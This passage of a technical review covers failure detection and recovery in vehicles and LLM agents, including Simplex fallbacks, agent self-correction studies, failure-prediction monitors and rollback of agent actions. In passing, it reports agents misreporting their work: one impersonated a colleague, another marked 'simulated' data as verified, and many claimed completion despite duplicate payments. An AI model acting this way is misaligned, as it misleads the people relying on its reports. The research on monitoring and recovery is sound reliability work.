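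Römer and colleagues measure lead time to the end of the run rather than to the mistake that caused the failure, which overstates how much of it is useful. An alarm 30% of the way through leaves 70% of the maximum running time, but the robot may already have knocked over the blocks. The researchers also chose the threshold type and other settings that scored best on these same tasks, which probably inflates every method's results somewhat.

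If such a robot failed in 10% of its runs, 1,000 runs would produce 91 correct alarms and 315 false ones, a precision of 22%. That may still be acceptable if an alarm only makes the robot pause and ask for help.

### The Simplex arrangement

An alarm only helps if something safe can take over. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system. A much simpler controller that engineers have verified stands by, and a decision module switches between the two. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because safety depends on the simple controller, the decision module, and the sensors and physical assumptions they rely on.

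The simple controller can't recover the system from every state. For example, a fast-moving vehicle two metres from a wall will hit it even if it brakes. The states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe form the recoverable region, and the decision module has to switch to that controller before the system leaves the region. Because the module checks only at intervals and switching takes time, it can leave the complex controller running only if every state the system could reach before the next possible switch takes effect is recoverable.

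Suppose a vehicle travels at speed *v* towards an obstacle. The simple controller brakes at a rate *b*, and the complex one could accelerate at up to *a*. If Δ is the time between checks plus the time it takes to switch, the complex controller may continue only while the clear distance *d* satisfies

d ≥ vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle could cover before the brakes act, and the last is the braking distance from the speed it could have reached by then. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If Δ is 0.3 seconds and the complex controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 49.8 metres, so a module that waited until the obstacle was 40 metres away would switch too late.

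This condition must hold whatever the complex controller does, whereas a learned predictor like FIPER only estimates whether a task will fail. FIPER could trigger a switch earlier, but it couldn't replace the physical condition because it missed 9% of failures at its most sensitive setting with both signals required.

Switching early can also cause problems. In a simulated navigation task, Shamszaman and colleagues blocked a robot's unsafe actions, which reduced safety violations from 186 to 45 per 1,000 steps but could leave the robot stuck. A recovery layer that searched for safe alternatives reduced violations to 11 and raised the success rate from 63.8% to 92.6%. The design resembles Simplex but doesn't provide the same kind of guarantee, since some violations remained.

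The complex controller may also perform badly when it regains control. *CRRL* (Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen, 2026) added a rule-based module to a trained driving policy in a simulator, which reversed the car when it stalled. The policy's results got worse in all three driving scenarios because it had never learned to continue from the positions where the module left the car. Policies trained with the module did better, and in 9 of 20 runs on a roundabout they never needed it. These are small simulated tests, but they suggest that developers should include the fallback in training.

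### The minimal risk condition

A road vehicle's safe fallback is usually to stop. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines the levels of driving automation. The previous version, which the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) summarises, defines a minimal risk condition as one to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't be completed. A vehicle stopped in a traffic lane can qualify, though stopping in a car park would be much safer.

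Level 3 and level 4 systems both do all the driving within their operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions their makers designed them for. When a serious fault occurs or the vehicle leaves that domain, a level 3 system is allowed to ask a person to take over, but a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

Some level 3 vehicles can pull over too. In SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an expert gives the example of a car that can stop on the shoulder but has a fault on a bridge without one. The car is still level 3 because it can't guarantee the fallback everywhere. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* adds that driving and performing the fallback are separate functions, and a system may be capable of only one. Therefore, only vehicles at level 4 and above count as recovering without human intervention.

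### Current rules for vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses, such as fixed routes and automated parking. Its definition of the minimal risk condition requires the vehicle to be stable and stopped. A person on board or at a remote centre may then ask the system to drive the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. In vehicles that also have a manual mode, control can pass between the driver and the system only at a standstill. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking can gain approval.

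The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. A system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must monitor its performance after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, some systems may rely on a fallback user. If that person doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach what the UN calls a mitigated risk condition by itself.

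The rules are not yet binding. They exist in two forms, draft UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation. The formal notice of the draft that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect only after that, if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. The global technical regulation applies in a country only once that country brings it into its own law. A country may decline to adopt it if it gives its reasons, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. NHTSA is separately consulting on exemptions that would allow companies to deploy automated vehicles commercially, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

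The UN requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for a complete stop with the parking brake on. It lists stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space as possible outcomes, which carry very different risks. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the draft, notes that manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place. This reporting item also would not cover a conflict with other traffic during the manoeuvre, although a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in 2023. Unless the final text or national rules cover these cases, reports under this item could make the fallback look safer than it is.

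## How often do LLM agents correct their own errors?

An LLM agent usually has to notice a mistake, fix it and carry on, because stopping, which can work for a vehicle, would leave its task unfinished. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was looking up a flight on Delta's website. It clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. One step later it recognised the mistake, and three steps after that it reopened Delta's site to continue the search.

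This agent received new evidence after its mistake because the browser responded to each action. Error messages from tools and failed software tests also provide such evidence. A model can also try to correct itself without new evidence by re-reading its answer for mistakes. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, and it is less reliable.

### Re-reading an answer

In the best-known early result, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own output that they can correct when the same errors appear to be someone else's. The paper calls this a blind spot and measured it at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding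 a word such as "But" or "However" after an error made correction more likely, which suggests that the models could often have fixed the error but didn't start looking for it.

More recent models can benefit from reviewing their answers, mainly when the answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to find true/false values for variables that satisfy logical formulas. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. The researchers also gave the models difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, where checking an answer can be almost as hard as finding it.

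| Model | Formulas, first answer | Formulas, revised | Multiple choice, first answer | Multiple choice, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% | 65.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

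On the formulas, no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. It also did worse after revision in a word game, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. Most of these models date from 2025, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

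A good model also has more right answers to spoil. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − A)R − AH

where *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *H* is the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision helps only if *A* is below *R*/(*R* + *H*). For example, Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, answered 89.3% of a set of yes/no reading questions correctly. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but accuracy still fell by 1.1 percentage points, because the break-even point was 86.5%. With the same rates, a model that started at 50% would have gained about 15 points.

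Across 29 open-weight models, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. All five revision instructions compared on the reading questions lowered average accuracy. A neutral one lowered it least, while those that pushed harder for a different answer changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

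A learned filter that decides when to revise can help, but not consistently. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only when the filter said to raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the filter eliminated that gain. Zhang describes the filter results as exploratory because the records are not complete enough to confirm that the test data were independent in every case.

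### Correction during a task

Agents correct considerably more of their errors when their environment responds to them. Duan and colleagues assembled ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 agent runs containing 1,403 errors. Without outside help, agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets or working across several applications, and 32.8% in web tasks.

| Model and type of task | Runs | Errors | Share corrected | Uncorrected errors per run |
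|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

The last column, calculated from the others, is probably the more useful measure of reliability. Kimi K2.5 corrected a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer and left slightly fewer uncorrected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all from 2025, produced 73% of the runs, so the overall rates may well be too low for agents in late 2026.

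The gap between desktop and web tasks is hard to interpret. The web agent used a different model and different software, and its records contain no screenshots. Duan and colleagues counted an error as corrected only if the record showed the correction, so they may have missed some corrections in web tasks.

The median delay from error to correction was two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though the longest delays were 78 and 48 steps. When agents showed signs of recognising an error, they usually did so about one step after making it. In 172 of the 725 corrected cases, they showed no sign of recognising the error. For instance, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product.

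Two LLMs proposed the labels for these errors, and three researchers checked every one. The researchers could see the LLMs' labels and explanations, which may have influenced their judgments.

Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they corrected every error, 18.0% where they corrected some and 20.6% where they corrected none. These associations don't show that correcting errors triples an agent's chance of success, because an easy task probably makes errors easier to correct and is also easier to complete, and a better model does better at both. The number of errors could explain why partial correction looks no better than none, since a run with partial correction must contain at least two errors, while a run with no correction may contain only one. To measure the effect of correction, researchers would have to correct errors in a random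 selection of runs, much as Azure randomised its responses to failing servers.

It is also unclear whether agents learn from correcting errors within a run. After correcting one error, agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. However, the types of error an agent has already corrected are probably easier ones, so it would correct them at an above-average rate even if it had learned nothing.

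### Evidence that agents don't use

New evidence helps only if the agent acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

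The researchers, from Villanova University, then analysed 95 other failed runs by six systems in which several agents work together. The runs came from two public datasets from 2025. In 68 of them (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on that evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

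Detection didn't lead to recovery either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong information, and only four removed part of it. A new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the wrong information, and the agents soon got stuck again.

The Villanova sample contains only failed runs, so these results don't necessarily contradict ReInBench, where agents corrected about half of their errors. If an agent corrects its only serious error and completes the task, the run isn't in the sample. For each failed run, Wang and colleagues also studied the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and nobody had fully corrected that fault, almost certainly. The agents did correct some other errors. In 11 runs, the annotator placed the fault later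 than the step that human labellers had blamed, usually because the agents had already repaired the earlier mistake.

The study therefore shows how correction fails but doesn't measure how often it fails. Its annotator was an LLM, Claude, and the researchers report no human check of its labels as a whole. Claude placed the fault within one step of the human-labelled mistake in 59% of the 88 runs where the researchers could compare them. An annotator that reads a whole run and knows it failed may also find the contrary evidence more obvious than it was to the agent during the run.

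A text search, which doesn't depend on the annotator, found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of one dataset's 58 hand-built runs. In 25 of these, the harness (the software around the model) then printed a final answer that no agent had written. About 16 of the 95 failed runs ended this way, so better self-correction alone might not have prevented these failures.

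### Predicting that an agent will fail

A separate monitor could use evidence that the agent overlooks. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide after every step whether to let a run continue or raise an alarm. It looks for the decisive error, the earliest step at which a different action could still have led to success. Many training examples came in pairs that showed the same run just before and just after the decisive error. Because the two differed only by that step, the model had to learn what made it a mistake.

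AgentForesight identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful runs. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful runs. AgentForesight's advantage was largest in mathematics and coding. On open-ended tasks, it scored 48.7 out of 100 for finding the exact step, on a measure that combines precision and recall, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 41.8.

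The false-alarm rate is probably understated. Zhang and colleagues wanted successful runs that were sound throughout, so they removed any with an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its goal. They also discarded runs in which the agents recovered from an error the researchers had inserted. The test set therefore has few errors that agents correct themselves, and a monitor is most likely to interrupt needlessly when agents make such errors.

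PrefixGuard needs less detailed training data, only a record of each run and whether it succeeded. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, describe how it works:

1. A fixed program sorts each step into fields, such as the action, the tool and the result.
2. A small neural network assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 types of event, which it has learned from past runs.
3. A second network, which keeps a running summary of these events, estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps.
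4. If the estimate passes a threshold, PrefixGuard raises an alarm. The threshold comes from successful runs, using the same conformal method as FIPER, and aims for false alarms in 10% of them.

In one test, an agent was trying to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. PrefixGuard raised an alarm at step 13 of 20. The agent kept repeating the same repairs, never switched the phone from its 2G setting, and handed the problem over unsolved.

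Across four benchmarks, PrefixGuard's average recall ranged from 56.1% to 93.0%. If an agent failed in 20% of its runs and 10% of its successful runs triggered false alarms, 1,000 runs would produce 80 false alarms and 112 to 186 correct ones, a precision of 58% to 70%. Setting PrefixGuard to look further ahead gave earlier warnings but sometimes lowered recall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with no special training, ranked risky runs far less accurately than PrefixGuard. Huang and colleagues did not test PrefixGuard on tasks or agents missing from its training data, so it may need retraining whenever an operator changes the agent.

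### Waiting or intervening

Even when a warning is correct, interrupting may be unnecessary because the agent may be about to fix the problem itself. The correction delays in ReInBench suggest that a short wait is often worthwhile. Out of 100 errors in desktop tasks, agents corrected about 55, at least half of them within two steps. After two steps, then, at least 27 errors have been corrected and at most 73 remain. Agents will correct at most 28 of those, so the chance that a remaining error will be self-corrected is 38% or less, down from 55% at the start.

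The rule for hardware warnings, *pL* > *c*, needs one change here, because help may not work. If *q* is the chance that an error costing *L* stays uncorrected, and help costing *c* would fix a share *s* of such errors, intervening pays when

qsL > c

If help fixes half of these errors, intervening immediately is worthwhile only if an uncorrected error costs more than 4.4 times as much as the help. After two steps, the required ratio falls to about 3.2. This calculation assumes that waiting does no harm. That is false if the agent's next action is to send a payment, because restoring the agent's own state would not bring the money back.

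Duan and colleagues' predictor, ReCoF, estimates *q* for each error as soon as it occurs, using the task's goal and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. Several small classifiers, trained on past errors with known outcomes, estimate the chance that the error will remain. An LLM separately gives a yes-or-no verdict. ReCoF weights each classifier's estimate according to that verdict, combines the estimates, and adjusts for the model that runs the agent.

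The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for corrected and uncorrected errors. An F1 score combines precision and recall. Asking an LLM directly was the simplest of the alternative methods and scored highest among them, though it tied with another for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Agent's model | Macro-F1, asking an LLM | Macro-F1, ReCoF | Uncorrected errors found, asking an LLM | Uncorrected errors found, ReCoF |
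|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 73.5% | 30 of 53 | about 40 of 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 74.2% | 13 of 23 | about 15 of 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7% | 73.0% | 8 of 18 | about 11 of 18 |

The test was small. Based on counts calculated from the published percentages, ReCoF's whole advantage in recall for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about two errors. Versions of AgentForesight and PrefixGuard adapted to this task scored between 47.5% and 68.9%, but their developers built the originals to predict whether a whole run would fail. The adapted AgentForesight also used a general-purpose LLM instead of its own trained model.

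The researchers also gave ReCoF the location of each error. A real system would have to find the error first, and AgentForesight pinpointed the decisive step in only about 60% of failed runs. More importantly, even an accurate forecast that an agent won't recover is of little use unless the available help works. Duan and colleagues carried out no interventions, so *s*, the share of stubborn errors that help would fix, is still unknown for these agents.

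### Matching the response to the cause

The right help depends on what went wrong. Retrying may work if a tool was briefly unavailable, but an agent that retrieved an outdated document will probably get the same one if it retries. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) use the term "recovery mismatch" for a recovery step that doesn't suit the failure. This happened in the Villanova runs, where a new plan kept the old false belief, and on Lablup's cluster, where the training job failed 30 times in a row.

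Babu and Agrawal propose an orchestrator, a program that manages an agent's steps and tools and chooses a response based on the type of failure.

| Signal | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or rate limit | Tool unavailable | Wait and retry, or use an equivalent tool |
| Tool rejects the request | Missing or invalid argument | Repair the argument |
| Old or insufficient evidence | Stale context | Search again or use another source |
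| Two sources disagree | Contradictory evidence | Check an independent source |
| Checker rejects the answer | Unsupported claim | Find evidence and rewrite the answer |
| The same action repeats | Agent stuck in a loop | Stop, then make a new plan from a stable earlier point |

Before making a new plan, the orchestrator tries local repairs that use little of its budget. The budget limits retries, new plans, time and cost, and every attempt counts against it, even a failed one. A verifier checks the result of each repair. If the verifier rejects it, the orchestrator treats the rejection as a new failure signal and chooses another response. Once the budget runs out, the orchestrator stops, returns a partial result, or passes the task to a person or a stronger model.

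Babu and Agrawal tested the orchestrator on 100 tasks with simulated tools and injected faults. It completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for simple retries, 93.8% for replanning after every failure, and 70.1% with no recovery. Choosing the right response mattered most when few recovery attempts were allowed. With one attempt, the orchestrator completed 94.0% of runs, while retrying completed 85.3% and replanning 88.2%. With five attempts, all three completed at least 99%.

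In another test, the orchestrator no longer classified the failure, and its success rate fell from 99.3% to 95.7%. Removing the matched responses had the same effect. Removing the verifier made no difference in that test because the injected faults produced visible signals. When tools returned plausible but wrong results, however, the orchestrator returned undetected wrong answers in 17.6% of cases without a verifier, slightly more than any simpler method, and in none with a verifier.

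The simulation probably understates how much mismatch matters. It drew faults again for each recovery attempt, so a retry could make a stale document current by chance. Simple retries succeeded in 73.1% of the runs with stale context, a success rate that seems very unlikely with a real document that nobody has updated. The test was too easy in other ways, because the faults came from a short list that the orchestrator already had responses for. Babu and Agrawal caution that the verifier's perfect score applies only to their fault templates. In a smaller test, where a live model chose the tools, every method completed every task, so that test can't show which method is better.

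### Remembering past fixes

An agent that keeps no record of a fix has to diagnose the same problem again in its next run. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta whose agents run experiments on recommendation models. For each model, the system keeps a playbook, which is a text file that lists past errors with their causes and fixes. Agents read it at the start of every session. For example, after three jobs failed on one generation of GPU, the system added the problem to the playbook, and agents chose a more stable generation from then on.

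Li and colleagues counted the operational fixes needed in 31 experiments on one model, such as resubmitting a failed job or changing a hardware setting. The average fell from 4.0 fixes per experiment at the start to 1.3 in experiments 5 to 20. Then the researchers switched to a new version of the underlying model, which needed different hardware and software. Some of the recorded settings no longer worked, and each of the next five experiments needed fixes. The last six averaged 0.5 fixes, and five of them needed none.

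Performance got worse again when the playbook went out of date, which is some evidence that the playbook mattered. But there was no comparison with agents that had no playbook, and the final figure amounts to three fixes, all in one experiment. The count also excludes debugging new code, so it covers only the kinds of problem that a playbook can prevent.

The system adds new entries to its playbook on the agent's judgment, without testing them first. Li and colleagues have seen no harm from this and argue that the entries are correct because they record real failures. However, an entry also gives a cause and a remedy, and either may be wrong even if the next attempt succeeds, as with ByteRobust's rollbacks. If an entry attributes a temporary network fault to hardware, the playbook could lead every later agent to avoid hardware that works.

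## What can be undone after an agent has acted?

Correcting an agent's plan doesn't reverse what the agent did under the old one. Suppose an agent is arranging a business trip. The harness saves a checkpoint, and the agent then books a hotel room and pays $400. The program crashes before it records the payment. The harness restores the checkpoint, in which the trip still has no hotel, so the agent books a second room and pays another $400.

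### Three kinds of state

The restore worked, but it led to a second payment because the trip involves three kinds of state and no checkpoint covers all three.

| State | In the example | What rollback does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's context and memory | Its plan and the steps it has taken | Brings back an earlier copy, so the agent forgets everything since |
| Files and databases the agent controls | A spreadsheet of travel costs | Brings back an earlier copy, if one exists |
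| Effects in services the agent doesn't control | The hotel booking and the card payment | Nothing |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The payment fails the second condition because the agent can't rewrite the hotel's accounts, and the third because the hotel has already acted on the booking.

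Even files can be hard to restore if other people use them. In tests on small text files, restoring the saved copy also erased edits someone else had made after the agent's. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so a simple comparison would have missed the loss.

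Waghmare and Sufi also gave draft reversibility ratings to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they rated 31 as exactly reversible and put 115 in the least reversible class. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, they gave the same rating as the draft to only 75 and rated 67 of the others as less reversible.

### Why a restored agent repeats its actions

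In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a case much like the hotel payment. An agent made a transfer through a simulated bank, which used reference numbers to detect duplicates. After a crash and a restore, the agent sent the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank accepted it as a new transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without. An ordinary program can usually be written to resend the same request, but a language model writes it anew. Even with randomness turned off, rounding differences on the GPU can change the wording.

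The frameworks developers use to build agents offer little protection against repeating actions. Zheng, Yang and colleagues surveyed 12 of them and found none that guaranteed each tool call took effect exactly once. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) measured how five frameworks resume interrupted work. LangGraph didn't repeat completed work after a planned pause, such as waiting for a person's approval, but did after a real crash. CrewAI reran completed steps, contrary to its documentation. When Khan had several processes resume the same LangGraph task after one approval, usually all of them carried out the approved action.

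### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that makes a repeated request harmless. It would prevent the second hotel payment as follows:

1. Before paying, the harness creates a key for this payment and saves it where a restore won't erase it.
2. The agent sends the key with the payment request.
3. The payment service charges the card and stores the result under the key.
4. After the crash and the restore, the harness finds the saved key and sends the same request again.
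5. The service recognises the key and returns the original receipt without charging the card.

The key works only if it stays the same, which is difficult if the model writes the request again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key that is a hash (a short code) calculated from the agent's identity, the type of action, the request's content and the approximate time. If the first request describes the payment as "hotel, 3 nights" and the second as "three-night hotel stay", the hashes differ and the service charges the card twice.

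*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a key calculated only from selected fields, such as the hotel and the amount, so rewording the description doesn't change the key. But if two colleagues each need a $400 room at the same hotel, their payments could have the same key, and the second colleague would get no room. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* that the text of a request can't show whether it repeats an earlier action. The harness has to record which action each request belongs to.

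The agent should probably save the whole request as well as the key. The payment company Stripe returns an error if a key is reused with different details. This prevents a double charge, unless the agent responds to the error by creating a new key. Stripe may delete keys after 24 hours, so restoring a checkpoint two days later could still cause a second payment. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises retrying with the same key and details for up to 24 hours, then stopping to find out what happened.

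*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) has the best measurements of how agents use keys. Li ran 25,930 trials with nine recent models in simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software deployment. The agents kept their memory throughout, so these trials test uncertain requests rather than restores. The table shows how often four of the models duplicated an action when only a few services accepted keys and when all of them did.

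| What went wrong | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The action took effect, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| The request timed out and took effect later | 61% | 9% |
| A batch was only partly completed | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, counting trials in which the action had not taken effect. When every service accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of trials. In the trials with late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but both retries with a new key did.

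Checking before retrying solves only part of the problem. Suppose the hotel payment times out and the agent finds no charge on the card. The request may be lost or still on its way, and the agent can't tell which. If it always pays again, it will pay twice whenever the first request arrives late. Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking avoided duplicates in only 84% of trials.

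Agents were sometimes safer when they had no way to check whether an action had gone through. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the actions that had no key but could be looked up, and only 13% of those that couldn't be looked up. When they couldn't look up an action, they usually asked a person. Users also can't rely on agents to report duplicates, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the trials that had one.

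### Compensation and sagas

If the second payment has already gone through, the remaining option is compensation, such as a refund. The standard method comes from databases. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) divides a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that it doesn't hold on to database resources that shorter transactions need. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the steps already completed.

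For the business trip, the saga might consist of booking a flight, booking a hotel and buying a conference ticket. If the conference is sold out, the agent works backwards, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. This requires the harness to have a reliable record of completed steps. It lacked one in the original example because the crash came before it had recorded the payment. The harness should record each step before starting it, so that it can identify which bookings to check after a crash.

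Compensation doesn't undo everything that happened in the meantime. The hotel may have turned away another guest while the agent held the room, and the traveller may have gone over a card limit. For this reason, Li still counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it. Compensation may also become impossible after a deadline, such as the end of free cancellation.

Some actions have no compensation. If the agent emails the traveller's passport number to the wrong person, deleting the sent message doesn't remove the number from the recipient's inbox or memory. Replacing a leaked password limits further harm, but someone may already have used it. An agent should leave such actions until last where possible, so that no later step can fail and make them pointless.

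### Rewinding files and context together

Several recent systems for agents restore what they can and keep track of the rest. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files together before each model decision. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind restores the context and files from that point, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue.

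In one test, an agent had to repair astronomy software and catalogue a set of images, including six deliberately damaged files. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. Without rewinding, the agent tried to recreate the damaged files but couldn't reproduce their exact contents. Restarting from the beginning restored the files but lost the finished repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the program, kept the repairs and completed the task.

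Across 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The 82 tasks probably favour rewinding because many involve operations that are hard to reverse, although each task can also be solved without rewinding.

Restoring only the context reduced success on the 82 tasks to 43.9%, well below the result without any rewinding. The files still contained later changes that the agent no longer remembered making. The hotel payment creates the same mismatch, which AgentRewind can't remove because it restores only the working files. If the agent chooses to rewind, it can mention the payment in its note, but there may be no note after a sudden crash.

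### Holding actions back

A harness can also delay actions that it can't reverse. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent changes a private copy of its files, and Cordon queues outgoing messages and payments. At the end, Cordon checks the whole sequence of steps, including where the information in each message came from. It then either applies the file changes and releases the queued actions, or discards them all.

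Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that would lead to a harmful action, such as sending out a secret copied from a log. An ordinary agent carried out the action every time. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of the 45 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around five types of risk that Cordon's checks were meant to catch, so Cordon may do less well on other risks. On two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, Cordon made little difference to the agent's results.

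They also tested rollback after a deliberately bad step. Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to undo the step, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. A reset with Git, the usual version-control software, left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task could not continue in any trial. Deleting leftover files as well allowed the task to continue in 12 of 15 trials. The other three failed because Git doesn't restore all file permissions.

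Cordon would probably have prevented the second hotel payment. It records each outgoing action as waiting or sent. After a crash, it resends a payment marked as sent only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it flags the payment for review. But Cordon covers only tools whose actions it can monitor and control. Holding back the hotel booking also wouldn't work if the agent needed the hotel's confirmation number to arrange an airport transfer.

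### Checking whether a restore is safe

Zheng, Song and colleagues consider when an agent can safely return to a checkpoint after something irreversible has happened. In their example, a school approves the purchase of one laptop. The agent authorises payment to one supplier, then restores an earlier checkpoint to compare another supplier. If the harness checks only the restored files, it may request approval again or pay both suppliers.

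Their checker uses a record that the agent can't change. The record contains the results that the task still requires, the actions already authorised, which requests refer to the same action, and which rules apply to requests made during the restore. The checker works in four steps:

1. It lists every way in which the task could still finish, given what has already happened.
2. It removes those that break a rule, such as paying both suppliers.
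3. It removes any that could lead to a point where a required result has no safe way to finish, and repeats this until nothing more needs removing.
4. If any remain, the harness allows only those. If none remain, it rejects the restore and produces a proof that no safe way exists.

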